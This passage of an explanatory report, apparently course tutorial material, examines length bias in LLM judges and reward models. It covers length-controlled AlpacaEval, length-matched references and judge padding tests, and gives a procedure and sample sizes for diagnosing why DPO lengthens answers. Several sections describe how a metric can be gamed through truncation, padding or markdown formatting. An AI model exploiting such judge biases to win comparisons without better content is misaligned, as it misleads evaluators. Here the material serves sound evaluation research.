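The usual adjustment comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, each with a baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo. A GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that another model's answer is better than the baseline. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to these probabilities:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

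Here $q$ is the predicted chance that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ on instruction $x$. The two $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths, and $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for instruction difficulty, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of $x$ for the baseline and the $\psi$ terms are the models' sensitivity to it.

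To estimate the result at equal length, they keep the fitted coefficients and set $\ell_m = \ell_b$. The tanh term becomes zero, which leaves

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

If $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is 0.2, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1 and the instruction term is zero, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a 72 percent chance of winning. The adjusted figure is 55 percent, which is a prediction about answers that were never written or judged.

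In 2024 the adjustment made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. When a GPT-4 model was told to be concise, its answers beat its own ordinary answers in 22.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 64.3 percent when it was told to give as much detail as possible. The adjustment narrowed this range to 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the voters may favour long answers too. The method was still in use in 2026, when *SP^2DPO* reported adjusted win rates beside the raw ones.

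Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own metric. They cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but a simple regression attributed the shortened answers' losses to their length and gave an adjusted win rate of 25.9 percent. A penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ lowered this to 12.2 percent.

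That penalty could cause the opposite error in a small experiment. If almost every DPO answer is longer than its SFT counterpart by a similar amount, the length term barely varies, and the regression can't separate length from quality. Because of the penalty, most of the effect then counts as quality, and the adjusted win rate stays too high.

AlpacaEval's usual baseline is also too strong for most student models. Alpaca 7B won only 2.6 percent of comparisons, so a real improvement in a smaller model might change only a handful of results. Comparing the DPO model with its own SFT model is more informative. Two models aren't enough to estimate each instruction's difficulty, but a student can drop that term and fit the other two.

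Arena-Hard-v2 has a similar adjustment, and its effect in one experiment depended on the type of prompt. Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning and no length control. On hard prompts, training raised the model's score by 5.4 points before adjustment but only 1.6 points after it. The trained model's adjusted score is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, so most of that 1.6-point gain could be noise. On creative writing, the adjustment reduced the gain only from 31.7 to 27.3 points. Length may therefore explain most of the improvement on hard prompts, but it can't explain most of the improvement in creative writing.

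### What happens to useful detail?

The regression removes every preference that is correlated with length. If the judge prefers longer answers because they include a worked example, $\phi_{m,b}$ rises just as it would if the judge preferred padding. Setting the length term to zero then removes the credit for the example.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared adjusted win rates with the choices of 25 people who work on or with language models. They prompted several models to give concise answers, detailed answers, or answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. The participants compared these answers with AlpacaEval's usual baseline and, separately, with GPT-4 answers of similar length.

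| Model and instruction | People, usual baseline | People, similar length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4, detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 7.2% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed, relevant and logical | 53.5% | 51.6% | 42.6% |

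The adjusted win rate is meant to estimate the result at equal length, so the second column is a fairer comparison than the first. For GPT-4's concise answers, the error against the second column is about 6 points. Hu and colleagues criticise the adjusted rate for differing from the first column, by 24 points for the same answers.

The adjusted win rate was still 9 points too low for both models' detailed, relevant and logical answers, which people liked even when length was similar. It was 18 points too high for Llama's concise answers, and the gap was even larger for Qwen1.5-72B. A likely reason for the overestimate is that concise answers are nearly always shorter than the baseline's, so the regression has few equal-length cases to learn from. A student should check how much the two models' answer lengths overlap before relying on the adjustment.

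### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, replaces the regression with new reference answers. GPT-4 wrote five answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference answer in the same length range.

They used it to test DPO on Tülu 2, a family of open chat models. The gains below are in percentage points of win rate. The last two columns show the factor by which DPO multiplied the odds of winning, calculated from the published win rates.

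| Size | Average words, before → after DPO | Gain, AlpacaEval | Gain, similar length | Odds multiplied, AlpacaEval | Odds multiplied, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.73 | 3.20 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.47 | 5.10 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.33 | 6.96 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

DPO lengthened answers by 39 to 45 percent. Against references of similar length, 68 to 84 percent of the gain remained when measured in percentage points, but only about half to two-thirds remained in log-odds, the scale the regression uses. Percentage points make the contribution of length look too small here because win rates are low and the models already won more often on AdapAlpaca before DPO, since its references are mostly shorter than AlpacaEval's.

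The references also match the answers only roughly in length. Those of up to 200 words average 146 words, while those of 200 to 400 words average 355. An answer that grows from 195 to 205 words is therefore compared with a reference more than twice as long as before. Tülu's average answer was close to 200 words before DPO and clearly longer afterwards, so many answers probably passed that length. AdapAlpaca may therefore underestimate how much DPO improved quality.

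Sampling error is also a problem. For the 7B model, matching the length reduced the gain by 1.5 points. If the four win rates behind that figure were independent, its 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 3.4 points either way. The benchmarks share prompts and Tülu answers, so the real error is probably smaller. The reduction appears at all three model sizes, which makes it more believable than any single result.

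### Judges do not all prefer longer answers

The choice of judge can change the size and even the direction of a length effect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models as judges on 50 pairs of answers. Most pairs consisted of a short answer and a padded version meant to add no new facts. Each judge's bias score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, with ties allowed.

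| Judge | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with scoring criteria, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the simple prompt, Llama and both Gemini models preferred padded answers, whereas Claude leaned towards shorter ones. But 50 pairs are too few to establish Claude's preference. Without ties, the 95 percent interval would extend about 0.28 on either side of Claude's score, well past zero. Claude's score also became positive under the other prompts, so the prompt can matter as much as the model.

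In a second test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length. With the simple prompt, every judge preferred the full version at least 88 percent of the time. These judges can therefore detect useful length, even though some also reward padding.

A student can run the same two tests on any judge before using it. The tests should include the exact prompt that the judge will receive later. A person should also check some of the padded answers, because 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers in Soumik's data were shorter than the originals.

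Judges can still favor formatting when responses are matched for length. When the same content was presented as plain prose and in markdown with headings and lists, four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown version. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose it 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 97 percent for those four judges. If DPO teaches a model to write more lists, the model could win length-matched comparisons without better content.

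A second judge is a useful check on rankings. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with a large Qwen model as the judge, the score for ordinary reinforcement learning on hard prompts fell from 21.0 to 14.3, but both judges ranked the four training methods in the same order. The size of a gain can therefore depend heavily on the judge even when the ranking stays the same.

### When the judge is a reward model

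In Stanford's course project, the judge is a reward model, which may have learned the same length bias as the student's model. If the preference pairs used to train both models favour long answers, DPO can teach the student's model to write more, and the judge will score this as an improvement.

Hu and colleagues found that chosen responses were generally longer in 14 common preference datasets. They also had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. This could partly reflect better content, not just length.

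Even a small length bias can affect a win rate. Suppose two models write equally good answers, and the difference between their scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge adds 0.25 points to one model's answers because they are longer, that model wins 60 percent of comparisons, which is the win rate Stanford expected from DPO.

The same bias can enter through the labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o with DPO on pairs labelled by a simple rule based on model size. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer but did poorly on AlpacaEval's length-adjusted score. The paper suggests that GPT-4o favoured long responses and that the adjustment removed the benefit of length. If so, unadjusted scores from a judge with the same preference would have hidden the problem.

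Not every reward model prefers long answers, and a general correction for length can make the bias worse. Fein and colleagues tested a published method that fits one relationship between length and reward across all prompts. For five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to different prompts were pooled. But within individual prompts, the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.088 to −0.228, so the correction turned a weak preference for long answers into a stronger preference for short ones. Fein and colleagues point out that length-controlled AlpacaEval, which also fits one length effect for all prompts, has a similar weakness.

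### A procedure for a small pipeline

The following procedure separates the main explanations without needing a large model:

1. Measure the length difference, chosen minus rejected, for every training pair. Record the mean, the median and the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer, both before and after truncation.
2. Sample answers from the SFT and DPO models using the same prompts, decoding settings and generation cap. Record the mean and median length, the share of answers that reach the cap, and a measure of repetition, such as the share of four-word sequences that appeared earlier in the same answer.
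3. Train with at least two values of β, such as 0.5 and 0.1, and three random seeds for each.
4. Repeat the β = 0.1 runs on length-balanced pairs, and again on the original pairs with shuffled labels.
5. Judge pairs of SFT and DPO answers with similar lengths, in random order, using a judge that has taken the padding and truncation tests.

This comes to 12 short DPO runs, all starting from the same SFT model. A student who can do only three or four should run the original, balanced and shuffled pairs once each, then use the fourth run, if there is one, to repeat the original condition with another seed.

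Balancing discards pairs, so the original-data run should use a random subset of the same size. Otherwise, a smaller length increase could result from less training. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs shuffles the labels. This removes the preference from the labels without changing the text or the lengths.

Shuffling the labels in a small dataset can create a length preference by accident. In HH, the difference between two responses' lengths has a standard deviation of about 104 tokens if the lengths are independent. With 10,000 pairs, the average gap after shuffling would typically be about 1 token in either direction. Under the simple rule (average gap divided by β), that gap would change length by about 10 tokens at β = 0.1. With 1,000 pairs, the accidental gap would typically be 3.3 tokens, nearly as large as the real gap of 3.9. The gap is therefore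 worth checking after shuffling, and the labels are worth redrawing if it isn't close to zero.

Finding length-matched pairs can take a lot of sampling. If answer lengths are independent and roughly exponential, with means of 78 tokens for the SFT model and 156 for the DPO model, only about 4.5 percent of random pairs will have lengths within 10 percent of each other. Sampling one answer per model for each of 256 prompts would then give about 11 usable pairs. Sampling eight answers per model would give 64 possible pairs per prompt, of which about three should match.

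The matched answers may be unusual because they tend to include the SFT model's longest answers and the DPO model's shortest. A student should report how many prompts had a match and avoid applying the result to answers outside the shared range of lengths. Singhal and colleagues' non-length reward gain, which compares average rewards within narrow length ranges, has the same limitation.

### What each explanation predicts

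The table shows what to expect if one explanation accounts for everything. A real run will probably mix several of them.

| Explanation | Original pairs | Balanced pairs | Shuffled labels | Length-matched win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data favour length itself | Median length rises, more so at lower β | Little growth | Little growth | About 50% |
| The data favour useful detail | Median length rises, then levels off | Little or some growth | Little growth | Often about 50% |
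| The SFT model or the software fails to stop | Many answers reach the cap even before DPO | Many still reach the cap | Many still reach the cap | About 50% among finished answers |
| DPO training itself lengthens answers | Length rises | Length rises | Length rises | 50% or lower |
| DPO improves quality without adding length | Little growth | Little growth | Little growth | Above 50% on original pairs |

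Changing β helps to distinguish a length preference in the data from a problem with stopping. If the data favour length, the simple rule predicts that answers will grow about five times as much at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.5. If the software ignores the end-of-turn marker, answers will run on at any β. But lowering β can't distinguish a length preference from a side effect of DPO, because both could become stronger as the model moves further from its reference. The shuffled labels are better for telling those two apart.

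Most of these tests can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If raters prefer responses that include a worked example, as in the earlier case, balancing removes this preference along with the length gap. Length matching mostly compares answers that both have an example or both lack one, so the win rate will be about 50 percent. Someone could easily conclude that DPO had taught the model only to pad its answers.

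A better test is to remove the extra text. Researchers can cut a sample of DPO answers to roughly the SFT model's length, keeping the main answer, and ask readers whether they prefer the full or the shortened version. If readers prefer the full version, the extra text was useful; otherwise, it was probably padding. Readers are a better choice than a reward model because the test depends on recognising padding.

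Using the prompts from Borisov and colleagues is an alternative that takes less work. If correct answers to the 126 factual questions and 118 one-line coding requests get longer, the extra length is likely to be padding. This test can miss padding that appears only in answers to open questions.

### How many responses are enough?

To compare two average lengths, a student needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

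responses from each model, where $\delta$ is the change to detect and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two models' lengths. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5 percent significance level. The standard deviations below come from the HH and TL;DR data that Park and colleagues describe.

| Situation | Standard deviations | Change in mean length | Responses per model |
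|---|---|---|---|
| HH, small change | 74 and 74 | 10 tokens | 860 |
| HH, length doubles | 74 and 74 | 78 tokens | 14 |
| HH, length and spread both double | 74 and 148 | 78 tokens | 35 |
| TL;DR, small change | 14 and 14 | 3 tokens | 340 |

A doubling in length is easy to detect, though 14 responses are too few to rely on when lengths are so skewed. The 256 responses that Park and colleagues sampled from each model would be enough to detect a change of about 18 tokens on HH. If both models answer the same prompts and their lengths have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them prompt by prompt halves the number needed, so 430 prompts would be enough to detect a change of 10 tokens.

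A few answers that never finish can make this estimate much less precise. If 1 percent of HH answers from both models run to 1,000 tokens, the standard deviation rises from 74 to about 118, and detecting a 10-token change takes about 2,200 responses per model. Such answers have less effect on the median length and on the average length of finished answers. Borisov and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their medians with a bootstrap. They draw prompts at random with replacement, recalculate the median, and repeat this 1,000 times. A student who samples several answers per prompt should also resample whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt aren't independent.

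Sampling more responses can't make up for having only one training run. Suppose average length varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 tokens. With three seeds for each of two methods, the 95 percent interval for the difference in average length extends about 11 tokens either way, however many responses each model writes. In three seed-matched comparisons on hard prompts, Weng and colleagues' method scored 57.3, 59.2 and 59.7 against another length-control method, where 50 is a tie. The seed made little difference there, but two of Huang and colleagues' four PPO runs at one billion parameters collapsed.

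Measuring a win rate takes more data than detecting a large change in length. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 6 points either way, and AlpacaEval's 805 instructions reduce this to about 3.5. An 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55 percent from 50 requires about 780 comparisons. With only 100 length-matched pairs, the interval is about 10 points either way, so a win rate of 55 percent could mean no improvement in quality or a large one.
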